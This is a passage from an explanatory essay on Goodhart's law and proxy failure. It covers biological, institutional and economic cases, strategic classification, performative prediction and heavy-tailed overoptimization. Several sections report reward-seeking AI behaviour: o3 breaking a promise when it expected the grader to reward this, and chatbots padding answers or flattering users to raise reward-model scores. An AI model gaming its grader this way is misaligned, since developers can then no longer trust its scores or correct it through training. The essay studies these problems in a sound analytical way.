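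Højmark and colleagues doubt that the fix for CoinRun would work on a reward-seeking model. The CoinRun researchers could add levels where the coin was away from the wall and reward agents that went to the coin. The equivalent for a reward-seeking model would be to train on cases where the grader's scores differ from what the developers intend. Since the grader's scores determine the reward, training on those cases would strengthen the behavior that the developers want to remove. A more accurate grader would make such cases rarer, but wherever its scores matched the developers' intentions, a reward-seeking model would still score as well as an honest one.

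## Proxy failure as a general property of goal-directed systems

Goodhart failures also happen where nobody trains a model. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that cases from government, business, biology and machine learning share one mechanism, which they call proxy failure. If they are right, the failures of trained models are one example of a risk in pursuing any goal through a proxy. This would only partly support the structural account, because they claim that there is always pressure toward failure, not that failure always follows.

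### Four roles and three propositions

The theory describes every case with the same four roles. The *regulator* is the part of a system that pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting others. The *goal* is the state the regulator tries to bring about. The *agents* are whatever the regulator rewards or selects, and the *proxy* is the output or property of the agents that the regulator uses in place of the goal. In a school system, for example, a government (the regulator) wants pupils to learn (the goal) and rewards teachers (the agents) for test scores (the proxy).

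Even something without a mind can be an agent in this sense, as long as it has several ways of producing the proxy and the regulator's feedback can influence which of them it uses.

John and colleagues make three main claims:

- Proposition A: a system with a goal will typically use a proxy to pursue it.
- Proposition B: using the proxy for feedback creates a pressure that pushes the proxy and the goal apart.
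- Proposition C: the proxy diverges from the goal when nothing in the system counterbalances or constrains this pressure.

Proponents of the view that proxy failure is a general property of goal-directed systems point to three limits that every regulator faces. A regulator can't observe most goals directly, and it can't foresee all the consequences of what the agents do. It also has to rank its options to choose consistently between them, which amounts to giving each option a single number. The first two limits force the regulator to leave things out. The need for a ranking doesn't do so by itself, because a single number can summarize many measurements.

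Proposition B requires that the feedback matters to the agents and that there are several ways to reach a high proxy value. For example, a teacher can discuss a novel that isn't on the exam, which helps pupils learn but doesn't affect their scores. Explaining a method that is on the exam improves both learning and scores, while drilling exam tricks raises only the scores. Once scores affect the teacher's pay, the teacher tends to spend more time on drilling and less on the novel.

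Whether this happens depends on how much effort each activity takes. If explaining the method were the quickest way to raise scores, teachers would do that, and the scores would still reflect what pupils know. John and colleagues say only that actions that raise the proxy alone often seem to take less effort. They also expect more complex systems to offer more of these shortcuts, but acknowledge that nobody has tested this hypothesis rigorously. Proposition B is therefore a generalization from experience that could be false for a particular system.

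### Rats in Hanoi and hormones in pregnancy

In 1902, French colonial officials in Hanoi wanted fewer rats because they feared an outbreak of plague. They paid rat catchers for each dead rat. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid for tails instead and offered every resident one cent per tail. Residents turned in thousands of tails, but people began to see live rats without tails, perhaps because catchers had released them to breed. Some residents farmed rats. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmed rats became worthless, so their owners released them and the rat population surged.

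The officials were the regulator, a smaller rat population was the goal, the residents were the agents and the tails were the proxy. The scheme added rats, so it seems to have left the city further from its goal. A better metric would have prevented some of the damage. Paying for corpses, the original proxy, kept residents from collecting the bounty on a rat and leaving it alive to breed, which paying for tails allowed. But it would not have prevented the farming, since people can farm rats for their corpses too.

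The biological case comes from work by Dakota McCoy, one of the theory's four authors, and the evolutionary biologist David Haig. Many mothers automatically abort embryos that seem unlikely to thrive. Luteinizing hormone in early pregnancy was originally a sign of an embryo's viability. Primate and horse embryos then evolved to make chorionic gonadotropin, a hormone that mimics it. Here the mother is the regulator, healthy offspring are the goal, embryos are the agents and the hormone signal is the proxy.

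An embryo whose genes happened to make it produce more of the hormone was more likely to survive, so those genes spread without any embryo intending to deceive its mother. Mothers then evolved to require more of the hormone, which favored embryos that produced still more. Some mutations also kept the hormone in the mother's blood for longer. McCoy and Haig call such an arms race a *proxy treadmill*. They infer the sequence of events from traces in the animals' genomes.

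The case is good evidence that a proxy can escalate without anyone intending it, but weaker evidence that this proxy failed. If healthy embryos can still produce more of the hormone than unhealthy ones, the hormone remains a useful signal at higher levels. John and colleagues accept that some proxies stay informative as they inflate.

Even so, the example helps fill a gap in Thomas and Uminsky's argument, since their cases mostly involve people who know what a number is for and distort it anyway. Paying people, reinforcing a behavior and natural selection all make whatever raised the proxy more common. Gradual changes to a model's parameters do this too, so a proxy can fail without anyone in the system wanting to cheat.

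### What holds the pressure back

John and colleagues use "failure" by analogy with market failure, to mean that a proxy diverges from its goal, not that it collapses. In a piece for the University of Bonn (2023), they write that the pressure on a proxy "doesn't necessarily lead to the measure becoming useless" and that much of their work is about what limits the damage.

One limit on proxy failure is a close causal link between the proxy and the goal. The red color of some birds and fish comes from pigments that many biologists consider a reliable sign of health, because producing the color depends on the animal's metabolism. But such links are hard to confirm. Some male fish make similar colors from other pigments that may take fewer resources to produce, and some male birds have feather structures that make the same amount of pigment look brighter.

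Selection among the regulators themselves also limits proxy failure. Suppose a company wants profit, so its sales department aims for revenue and rewards staff for the number of calls they make. The staff can make more calls by keeping each one short, even if they sell less. If this hurts profits enough, managers will change the rule or the company will go bankrupt. John and colleagues call this a *proxy cascade*, in which pressure at the top of a hierarchy limits failure at every level below.

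They contrast it with an apocryphal story about a Soviet nail factory that made millions of flimsy nails when it was rewarded for their number, and a single enormous nail when it was rewarded for their weight. Changing the proxy replaced one failure with another, as the structural account predicts. On this theory, that happened because no market punished the planners for choosing a bad proxy. But a cascade aligns the lower levels with whatever proxy is at the top, so a market that selects for profit can keep a company's sales targets in line with profit while the company pollutes a river.

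Proposition C could easily become impossible to refute, because its defenders could explain any proxy's failure by strong pressure and any proxy's survival by some constraint that counterbalanced the pressure. The theory would then fit both Hanoi's rat bounty, which failed, and ImageNet accuracy, which still ranked models correctly after years of competition. To test the theory, someone would have to measure the pressure and the constraints separately, before seeing whether the proxy fails.

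In a commentary published with the article, the biologist Keith Harris shows how this could look for animal signals by comparing three rates: how fast senders increase a signal (Δs), how fast the signal becomes easier to make (Δm), and how fast receivers change their preference for it (Δp).

- If Δp is much larger than Δs, and Δs is much larger than Δm, receivers can start to ignore an inflated signal, and costly signals can stay reliable.
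- If Δm is larger than Δs, even costly signals eventually inflate, unless Δs is very low.
- If Δp is small compared with Δs, inflated signals can persist for longer.

This is a map of existing models, not a finished theory, and Harris says that finding the exact conditions would require a full model. But it replaces a vague balance of forces with quantities that biologists could try to estimate.

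### The older ideas

Campbell's law is the closest ancestor of the theory. In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator and the more it will distort the process it monitors. Like John and colleagues, he described a pressure that varies in strength. He went further than Strathern by claiming that the goal itself suffers. In his view, high-stakes testing makes scores less informative and can also make teaching worse.

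The management scholar Steven Kerr described a different mistake in a 1975 article, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*. Lincoln Electric once planned to pay its typists for each keystroke, and typists apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key. Keystrokes were a poor proxy for useful typing from the beginning. Kerr's idea fits the metric-based account well, because an employer who can measure B can correct the mistake by rewarding B.

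Goal displacement, which the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1940, happens inside the institution that sets the rules. Officials introduce a procedure as a means to some end and gradually come to treat following it as the end. An agency might keep counting completed forms long after everyone has stopped asking whether the forms help the public. This can happen even if the proxy gets no worse, because the officials have stopped comparing it with the goal.

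The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term *value capture* for a similar problem with a person's own values. Someone might buy a step counter to become healthier, grow attached to the daily count, and end up walking on a sore foot to reach it. The metric has changed what this person wants, and by the new standard nothing has gone wrong. A theory that compares a proxy with a fixed goal can therefore fail to account for the loss unless it includes the original goal.

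The four roles can describe all these cases, but the damage occurs in different places. Campbell describes an indicator that becomes corrupted when people use it to make decisions, Kerr describes a badly chosen reward, and Merton and Nguyen describe a proxy that replaces the goal. A remedy for one problem won't necessarily help with another. A better test would help Kerr's employer, for example, but it might be even more likely to replace a person's own values.

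### A language model in the four roles

Training a chatbot on a reward model also fits the scheme:

| Role | Hanoi | Early pregnancy | Training on a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Colonial officials | Mother | Developers and their training program |
| Goal | Fewer rats | Healthy offspring | Helpful answers |
| Agents | Residents | Embryos | The chatbot, or its possible ways of answering |
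| Proxy | Rat tails | Hormone signal | The reward model's score |

The agent is the part of the framework that fits machine learning least well. John and colleagues treat an AI system's possible strategies or outcomes as the agents, and its architecture as the regulator. This makes training look like the embryo case, where selection favors some variants over others and none of them has a plan. But in the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, the late version of o3 broke a promise when it believed the grader would reward this, which is more like a Hanoi resident seeking the bounty. Which comparison is better may depend on how far training has gone.

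In machine learning, the regulator's role is also split between the training program and its developers. The officials in Hanoi both wanted fewer rats and paid for the tails, so they could stop paying when they saw a rat without one. A training program computes scores and updates parameters, but has no information about helpfulness beyond the scores. Only the developers can notice that the answers are getting worse. If they keep the reward model fixed during a training run, Harris's Δp is zero, and nothing in the run would penalize an inflated score. The treadmill then operates between runs, when developers train a new reward model to detect the latest ways of inflating the score.

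Finally, the reward model is itself an agent in another loop, because developers select it for how well it predicts human judgments. This chain resembles the proxy cascade in a company. Users are at the top, and they can leave for a competitor. Competition would push developers to provide helpful answers if users could recognize them. It would do much less to reduce flattery, because users who enjoy it may stay.

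### Whose failure is it?

Several of the commentaries question whether failure is a property of the system. The philosopher Tuomas Pernu sees proxy failure as a feature of *adaptive control*, in which a controller has to steer a target under uncertain or changing conditions. He argues that in proxy failure the target also adjusts to the controller, so each acts as a controller of the other. Which of them has failed depends on the observer's point of view. Drug addiction, for example, is a failure given a person's long-term aims, even though the brain's dopamine system is working as it should.

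Pernu's account is more general than the original, but it makes "failure" depend on which goal the observer chooses. John and colleagues accept much of this. They say that calling something a proxy failure requires attributing a specific goal to the system, and give the example of artificial sweeteners. Sweetness is the body's proxy for energy, and sweeteners break that connection, which is why people on a diet use them.

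Their biological examples show how much depends on this choice. Some marsupials bear more young than they have teats. One researcher watched 18 newborn opossums compete for 13 teats. In the theory, the newborns' speed in reaching a teat is the mother's proxy for their quality, and the young respond by growing very strong forearms, which could let a less healthy infant beat a healthier one. Peter Nonacs, an evolutionary biologist, objects that an infant gains nothing by winning a teat if it then dies before it can reproduce. Selection should therefore favor the best balance between strong arms and later survival, which is also what the mother needs.

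He makes the same kind of objection about peacocks. A peahen's preference for large, bright tails looks like a failure if her goal is healthy sons, but it serves her well if her goal is many grandchildren, because other females will choose sons with such tails. Developers can avoid this ambiguity by stating the goal before they train a model, which any fair test of the metric-based account also requires.

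José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, a social psychologist, doubts that a goal can always be stated. People have translated liberty, justice and sanctity into many different proxies, and he argues that the goal is often the problem, because no measure could capture such an abstract idea. In the case of the dead rats, he blames the French goal of building an ideal new France in Asia, where the new sewers were a perfect home for rats, rather than the use of a body count as a proxy.

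He also doubts that selection removes bad proxies. Churches have lasted for centuries even though performing rites doesn't guarantee sanctity, and he thinks an institution can survive on the illusion of reaching its goal. Both accounts of Goodhart failure face a problem if there is no fact about what a measure should track, because designers then can't repair the measure and it is hard to say how far optimization has led away from the goal. The objection is strong for a chatbot's helpfulness but very weak for coding tasks with a clear specification.

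### Bad proxies that don't get worse

The psychologist Bruce Burns asks why some proxies last. People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which is called the availability heuristic. Doctors can choose a treatment for heart-attack patients by asking at most three yes-or-no questions. Such rules sometimes give wrong answers, but they don't seem to get worse with use.

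Burns suggests that these proxies last because the goals of the regulator and the agents don't conflict. A person's memory has no aims that would undermine the person's decisions, and doctors and hospitals both want patients to recover. In Hanoi, by contrast, the residents wanted an income more than they wanted fewer rats. Burns concludes that aligning goals better may help more than improving the proxy. John and colleagues likewise suggest that companies can reduce proxy failure by getting employees to care about the company's purpose.

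But his examples have another explanation. Nothing rewards a memory for coming to mind easily, so the feedback that Proposition B requires is missing. Failure doesn't require conflicting goals either, because the program that predicted the area of tiles overfitted without having any goals. Aligning goals could still help with a system that has its own aims, but developers would need to do it without relying on another proxy.

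Jakob Kapeller and three colleagues, who study the economics and sociology of science, distinguish proxies that fail from proxies that are bad from the start. Their example of the second kind is the profits of scientific publishers, whose margins range from 20 to 40%. These profits owe a lot to public subsidies, copyright and researchers who write and review papers for free, so they are a poor measure of how well the publishers perform, even if no feedback loop widens the gap between profit and performance.

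The health algorithm's cost label was also bad from the start, so the success of a better label is little evidence for or against Proposition B. Kapeller and his colleagues suggest checking which of the theory's own examples involve a feedback loop. Until somebody does this, the number of examples is weak evidence for a common mechanism.

### Many proxies at once

A further commentary argues that proxy failure in academia goes well beyond what the theory describes. It describes players who reinforce each other's proxy failures, outsiders who exploit the players' proxies, and "predatory proxies" that consume the goal itself. Haig's commentary gives an example of mutual reinforcement. Universities judge students by their grades and teachers by student evaluations. Teachers who give good grades get good evaluations, so both numbers rise and the grades lose their meaning. Fixing only one measure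 would leave a strong incentive to distort the other.

Other commentators think that more proxies can help. Heather Browning and Walter Veit describe how animal welfare researchers relied on signs of stress, such as hormone levels in the blood, and partly because of this overlooked whether animals had good experiences. They expect a few carefully chosen measures of different aspects of welfare to be stable, so that researchers would not have to keep finding new ones. Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues argue for a changing and diverse population of proxies and agents, because optimizing any single proxy too strongly leads away from the goal.

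Some evidence from social media suggests that changing the measure can help. Claire Robertson and colleagues point out that platforms use attention as a proxy for what people want to see, although threatening and divisive posts attract attention from people who say they don't want them. They cite experiments in which adding buttons such as "trust" and "distrust" made users better at telling true posts from false ones and more likely to share accurate information. Because the users were the same kind of people with the same habits, this supports the view that the metric is at fault. But the experiments don't show what would happen after people had spent years trying to collect "trust" clicks.

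Both sides of this disagreement could be right. Using several proxies protects a goal when their errors differ and gaming one proxy worsens another. Haig's example doesn't meet the second condition, because gaming either number improves both.

### Do the theorems support the theory?

John and colleagues cite machine-learning research, including work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, as evidence that proxy failure doesn't require intentional gaming, so their theory can't count as independent support for the same results. They also say that each existing model is specific to its field, and that it is unclear how the models relate to each other or what a formal model of the general mechanism would look like.

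Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is the best support for Proposition B. The teacher who drops the novel and the opossum with oversized forearms both fit it, because each shifts limited resources away from what the proxy omits. But neither the theorem nor Holmstrom and Milgrom's model covers the worst part of the Hanoi case, because farming rats harmed the goal directly rather than diverting resources from it.

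The theorem of Skalse and colleagues supports only one premise of Proposition B, that harmful ways of raising the proxy exist. The proposition also requires that these ways take few resources or be easy to find, which the theorem implies nothing about. Experiments would have to test this, and the results could differ between learning systems.

The results about noisy selection only resemble the theory. In the normal case, the proxy is a poor guide among the finalists because of which candidates remain, not because any candidate has changed to score better. John and colleagues recognize this difference and divide Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms into problems of inference and problems of control. In problems of inference (regressional and extremal failure), the world stays the same and the optimizer moves to a region where the proxy is less accurate. In problems of control (causal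 and adversarial failure), acting on the proxy changes the world.

Proposition C has the least mathematical support, because these theorems mostly leave out the forces that might counterbalance the pressure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let designers replace the proxy, but their optimizer pursues each new proxy and does not act to influence the choice of the next one. In a treadmill, the regulator and the agents both adapt, and none of these theorems establishes which side would win.

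## Structural models in economics: people who respond to the predictor

Economists have models in which the people being measured and whoever sets the measure adapt to each other. In the simplest of these models, whoever sets the measure can fully cancel the effect of gaming, provided they know how hard the measure is to game.

These models answer the *Lucas critique*, an objection to economic forecasting. In 1976, the American economist Robert Lucas argued that a relation estimated under one policy is a poor guide to what will happen under another, because people take the policy into account when they make decisions. Suppose a government has occasionally sent out one-off tax rebates, and households spent 20 cents of each dollar and saved the rest. If the government makes the rebate annual, households can count on it and will probably spend much more, so the 20-cent figure would be too low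 even though it was correct for one-off rebates.

To predict the effect of the new policy, an economist needs a structural model, which describes how people make choices. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, quote a definition under which such a model must specify people's preferences, the technology available to them and what they know.

### How much a gamed prediction overshoots

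Hennessy and Goodhart apply this idea to a statistician who fits a linear formula to records from people who had no reason to alter them. The statistician then publishes the formula and uses it on new people, who want a high prediction and can alter their inputs at a known cost. For example, a lender might use applicants' savings to predict how much they can repay, and an applicant might borrow from a cousin to make their savings look larger.

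Let b be the formula's slope, so that raising the input by m raises the prediction by bm. If this alteration costs the applicant cm²/2, the net gain is

bm − cm²/2

The gain is largest where its derivative, b − cm, is zero, so the applicant chooses m = b/c. The true input hasn't changed, so the prediction is too high by b × b/c = b²/c. Hennessy and Goodhart let the cost rise with any power of m above 1, and their formula gives the same result when the power is 2.

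With b = 0.8 and c = 4, the applicant raises the input by 0.2, at a cost of 0.08, and the prediction is 0.16 too high. Halving b to 0.4 cuts the excess to 0.04, a quarter of what it was, because the applicant changes the input half as much and each unit of change raises the prediction half as much.

Everyone in this example has the same costs and raises their input by the same amount, so the predictions are too high but still rank applicants correctly. Gaming does more damage when costs differ. Suppose Ann's true input is 1 and her c is 4, while Ben's true input is 0.6 and his c is 1. Ann reports 1.2 and Ben reports 1.4, so Ben gets the higher prediction although Ann is the better risk.

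### Why shrinking the coefficients helps, and when it doesn't

Statisticians often shrink the coefficients of a formula to reduce overfitting. *Ridge* regression limits the sum of their squares, and *lasso* limits the sum of their absolute values, which usually sets some to exactly zero. Hennessy and Goodhart show that both methods also limit gaming.

If a formula has several inputs, and altering each has the same quadratic cost, the total excess is the sum of the squared coefficients divided by c. Ridge regression that limits the sum of the squared coefficients to t therefore limits the excess to t/c. Lasso limits the sum of the absolute coefficients, which matches the excess only in an extreme case, where altering an input by less than one unit costs almost nothing and altering it by more is prohibitively expensive. Everyone then alters each input by about one unit, whatever its coefficient.

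But the penalties are a crude remedy, because shrinking a coefficient also discards real information. In the example with b = 0.8, someone whose true input is one unit above average should get a prediction 0.8 above average. If the statistician halves the slope and keeps the average prediction on the clean data correct, this person's prediction goes from 0.16 too high to 0.36 too low.

The penalties can also shrink the wrong coefficient when some inputs are easier to alter than others. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) simulate a case where the more predictive of two inputs is eight times easier to alter. Lasso drops the less predictive input first, so it keeps the one people will game.

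### Correcting the prediction instead

A statistician who knows the costs can do better. If everyone will raise their prediction by 0.16, the statistician can keep the slope at 0.8 and subtract 0.16 from every prediction. A person whose true input is 1 then reports 1.2 and gets 0.96 − 0.16 = 0.8, as the clean formula would have given. Hennessy and Goodhart call such a prediction *manipulation-proof*.

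The correction is different when costs depend on the percentage by which people alter an input, as may be more realistic for a company's accounts. A company with larger true figures then inflates them by more, so the statistician has to lower the slope. With quadratic costs, the new slope s solves

s + s²/c = b

For b = 0.8 and c = 4, it is about 0.68. If higher debt lowers the prediction, a steeper negative slope makes people hide more of their debt, so the equation doesn't always have a solution. With c = 4, it has none when the clean coefficient is below −1.

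For other kinds of cost, Hennessy and Goodhart propose a general procedure. The statistician tries candidate coefficients, calculates how the people in the clean records would have changed their inputs in response, and chooses the coefficients with the lowest prediction error on these altered records. The procedure reproduces both of the corrections above.

Here the economist's structural model supports the metric-based account. Any published formula that rewards a high input gives people a reason to game it, but changing the formula restores its accuracy even though the people and their incentives stay the same.

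In the first example, people are no better off when everyone alters the input, because the correction cancels the gain and each person still bears a cost of 0.08. Nobody benefits from stopping alone, because an honest applicant would get a prediction 0.16 too low. A statistician who cares only about accuracy ignores these costs. Hennessy and Goodhart prove that in ridge regression, such a statistician shrinks the coefficients less than would be best for society. Averaging different models reduces the costs. If two formulas each put a slope of 0.8 on a different input, their average puts 0.4 on each, and the cost per person falls from 0.08 to 0.04.

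Encouraging gaming can even be the best policy. *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, by Gamba and Hennesy, considers borrowers who either inflate a figure by a fixed amount or leave it alone. If the figure is predictive enough, the lender does best to give it a steeper slope than it has in the clean data, so that every borrower inflates it, and then subtract the same amount from everyone's score.

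### A test in Kenya

Outside these models, some people find it harder than others to change their behavior, and nobody knows in advance how hard. Björkegren and colleagues measured this in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, much as lenders there do to set credit limits. In some weeks, the app paid them to change a single behavior, such as sending more texts, and the researchers used the size of the response to estimate how hard that behavior was to change. Outgoing messages were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming 2.5 times easier than those at the 10th.

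The researchers then offered people up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. Some participants saw how the app made its guess. This transparency reduced the performance of standard prediction rules by 23% on average. Rules that gave less weight to behaviors that were easy to change lost about 8%.

This is good evidence that the repair works on real people, though a week of small payments is a mild test. Phone use also explained only about 2% of the variation in income and in intelligence to begin with. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) is a revised version of the paper.

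In a simulation chosen to show how standard methods can fail, the average squared error of ordinary regression rose from 0.27 to about 3,961 once people responded. A rule that anticipated the response had an error of 1.9. When that rule was deliberately built on estimates that doubled the difficulty of changing behavior and ignored links between behaviors, its error was still only 10.8. Rough estimates of that difficulty were therefore far better than none, but no rule got back to 0.27, because people differed in how easily they could game it.

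### Strategic classification

Many decisions are yes or no, such as whether to admit a student. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model them as a game. A player called Jury publishes a classifier f, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A second player, Contestant, has a true input x and can change it to y at a cost c(x, y). Contestant chooses

Δ(x) = the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y)

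Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected Contestant changes the input only if this costs less than 2. Jury wants to classify people according to their original inputs. If h is the correct classification, the best that Jury can do is the *strategic maximum*, the highest value of

Pr[h(x) = f(Δ(x))]

that any classifier f can achieve.

Their example starts from the finding that children do better at school if their parents own more books. If a school used this to admit students, parents would buy books that nobody reads. Suppose the children who will do well are exactly those whose parents own at least 50 books, admission is worth 2 to parents, and each extra book costs 0.05. Parents will then buy up to 39 extra books, but not 40, which would cost as much as admission is worth. If the school sets its cutoff at 89 books, parents with 50 will buy 39 more and parents with 49 will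 buy none. The school will admit exactly the children who will do well, but many families will pay for useless books.

This works because books cost money. If they were free, any rule that admitted some children would admit all of them, and the strategic maximum would be no better than treating everyone alike. Structural models can therefore show when no repair is possible.

Finding the best classifier can also be hard. For costs of the form max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}, which include the cost of books, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that gets as close as one likes to the strategic maximum. They prove that for general costs even getting close is *NP-hard*, so there is probably no efficient method that always works. In tests on spam from a Brazilian social network, their algorithm beat a standard classifier even when its cost estimates were substantially wrong.

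*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out that an institution that hides its classifier no longer knows what rule people think they face. If it designs the classifier for people who know the rule, it may prepare for the wrong response. An institution can also learn from people's responses. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies this in repeated play. It compares the learner with the best fixed classifier in hindsight and accounts for how people would have responded differently to that classifier.

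### Performative prediction

Predictions can also change what happens when nobody is gaming them. If a bank thinks a borrower is risky, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, define the *performative risk* of a model with parameters θ as

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ is the loss on a case Z, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results from using the model. In ordinary training, the distribution stays fixed while θ changes. Strategic classification is the special case in which D(θ) comes from people choosing their best responses.

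Organizations usually deal with shifting data by retraining. For example, suppose 100 cars would cross a bridge if there were no traffic forecast, and one driver stays away for every two cars forecast. If the forecast is 100, 50 cars cross. Retraining on this lowers the forecast to 50, so 75 cars cross. The next forecast is 75, and 62.5 cars cross. The forecasts settle at about 67, which is *performatively stable*, meaning that the model is the best one for the data that result from using it. If one driver stayed away for every car forecast, the forecasts would alternate between 100 and 0 forever.

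Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. In the bridge example, γ/β is 1, and ε is 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second. The theorem requires people's response to be weak and smooth enough, but it doesn't require anyone to know their costs or preferences.

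A stable model isn't necessarily *performatively optimal*, which means having the lowest performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, and their formulas also describe a bank with two equally large groups of borrowers. Suppose the riskier group defaults 70% of the time, plus 0.2 percentage points for every point by which its predicted risk exceeds 50%. The safer group mirrors this, defaulting 30% of the time, minus 0.2 points for every point by which its predicted risk falls below 50%. The stable prediction for the riskier group is 75%, which matches its actual default rate. But the prediction with the lowest performative risk is about 83%. It raises the default rate to only about 77%, so it is almost seven points too high. The average squared error still falls from 0.188 to 0.183, because defaults are easier to predict when the default rate is further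 from 50%.

Performative risk is itself a proxy, because a bank that minimized it would push some borrowers into default to make them more predictable. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) also distinguishes wanting accurate predictions from wanting a particular outcome.

A stable model can even be the one with the highest performative risk, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to it. Perdomo and colleagues do prove that stable and optimal models are close together when people respond weakly and the loss meets certain conditions.

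### When nobody outside the model adapts

If using a model doesn't change the data, D(θ) is the same for every θ, and the stable, optimal and ordinary solutions coincide. This is true of the program that predicts the area of tiles. It can still overfit, for the reasons Maier and colleagues give, but the Lucas critique doesn't apply because tiles don't respond to predictions.

A chatbot trained on a reward model is more like the applicants. Suppose the reward model adds b points per unit of length, because long answers in its training data tended to be good. Developers commonly add a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the chatbot has moved from the original. If the original answers' lengths follow a normal distribution with variance σ² and the penalty has weight λ, raising the average length by m adds a penalty of λm²/(2σ²). This equals the applicant's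 cost with c = λ/σ², so training lengthens the answers by b/c on average. Developers can calculate c because they choose λ and can measure σ².

The correction that worked for the lender fails here. Subtracting b²/c from every score makes the average score accurate again, but the chatbot pads its answers as much as before. The lender could tolerate gaming because it only wanted to know the applicants' true inputs, but the developers want good answers, and the padding is part of what users get. The cruder remedy of reducing b or raising c does carry over, and so does its drawback, which is that the chatbot also learns less from whatever the reward model gets right.

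A better remedy would be to reward length only as far as it improves an answer, which requires knowing when length causes the improvement. The problem here is Manheim and Garrabrant's causal mechanism, which, unlike their adversarial mechanism, needs no second party. Gao, Schulman and Hilton describe the same possibility for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), with informativeness making answers both longer and better. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

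In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2025) conclude that a learner that ignores the causal structure of its data ends up with a proxy misaligned with the goal. They distinguish three structures. One is ordinary confounding, in which a hidden factor influences two others, as when informativeness affects both length and quality. The other two are a new structure they call "mirror confounding" and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work. Since what the learner ignores can cause failure, their result counts against the idea that every failure comes from a badly chosen metric. But it doesn't show that failure is inevitable, because a learner that takes the causal structure into account might avoid it. Misalignment can also mean anything from a small shortfall on the goal to a decline in it.

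Performative prediction carries over more directly. Perdomo and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can be seen as a case of it, because a policy's actions determine which situations it meets. Developers do something similar to the bridge forecaster when they collect new human judgments of a chatbot's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them. But the convergence theorem gives them little assurance, because it requires a loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks generally lack, and a weak response to each update, which a strongly optimized chatbot may lack.

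An economist's structural model has to specify an agent's goals, possible actions and information. This is harder for a language model that acts on its beliefs about the grader, as the late version of o3 did in the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, than for a loan applicant. Economists can usually assume that applicants want a higher score both before and after the lender publishes its formula. But the effect of o3's beliefs about the grader grew so much during training that a model of its responses estimated early on would have been badly wrong by the end.

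## Whether more optimization normally makes things worse

A proxy can become less accurate under optimization while the goal keeps improving. In the normal case, for example, the top-scoring item is worse than the best one but far better than a random pick. Defenders of the structural account often make the stronger claim that enough optimization will normally bring the goal down again. Whether this happens depends on how large the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal can get, and on whether the largest discrepancies occur in good outcomes or bad ones.

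### A million candidates

Suppose the goal values of a million candidates follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For most candidates, the proxy equals the goal value, but for one in 10,000 it equals the goal value plus an error drawn uniformly between 10 and 1,000. The errors are unrelated to the goal values, so these 100 candidates have an average goal value of about 0.

| Candidates kept, by proxy score | Average goal value |
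|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Top 100,000 | 1.8 |
| Top 10,000 (1%) | 2.6 |
| Top 1,000 | 3.1 |
| Top 200 | 2.0 |
| Top 100 | about 0 |

The best goal value in the pool is about 4.9, so the candidates with errors take all of the top 100 places. They make up only 1% of the top 10,000 and hardly affect its average. The goal rises, peaks and then falls, which is overoptimization, but it falls only to the level a random choice would have given, so there is no net decline.

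An ordinary test of the proxy on a random sample of 1,000 candidates would probably miss the problem, because there is a 90% chance that none of them has an error.

### How heavy tails undo selection

The 100 errors resemble a heavy tail. The discrepancy ξ has a heavy tail if, for every t > 0, e^(tx) × P(ξ > x) grows without limit as x grows. In other words, large values of ξ become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. Power laws, where P(ξ > x) shrinks in proportion to some power of 1/x, have heavy tails, and normal distributions have light ones.

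In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two results about a proxy M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and the discrepancy ξ is independent of G. They keep only the candidates for which M is at least t, and let t grow without limit.

- The average goal value returns to the average of the whole pool if G has a finite mean, ξ is *subexponential*, and tᵖ × P(G > t) / P(ξ > t) goes to 0 for some p > 1. Subexponential is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. It means that the sum of two independent draws exceeds a very high value about twice as often as one draw does. The last condition makes the discrepancy's tail clearly heavier than the goal's.
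- The average goal value rises without limit if P(ξ > t + 1) / P(ξ > t) goes to 0, and G has a finite mean and no upper bound.

An exponential discrepancy meets neither set of conditions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out its effect when goal values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the discrepancy averages 0.1, the average goal value rises to 0.9 as selection gets stricter, then stays there. This is their weak Goodhart's law. If the discrepancy follows a power law instead, the average rises, then falls back to 0.5, the average of the pool.

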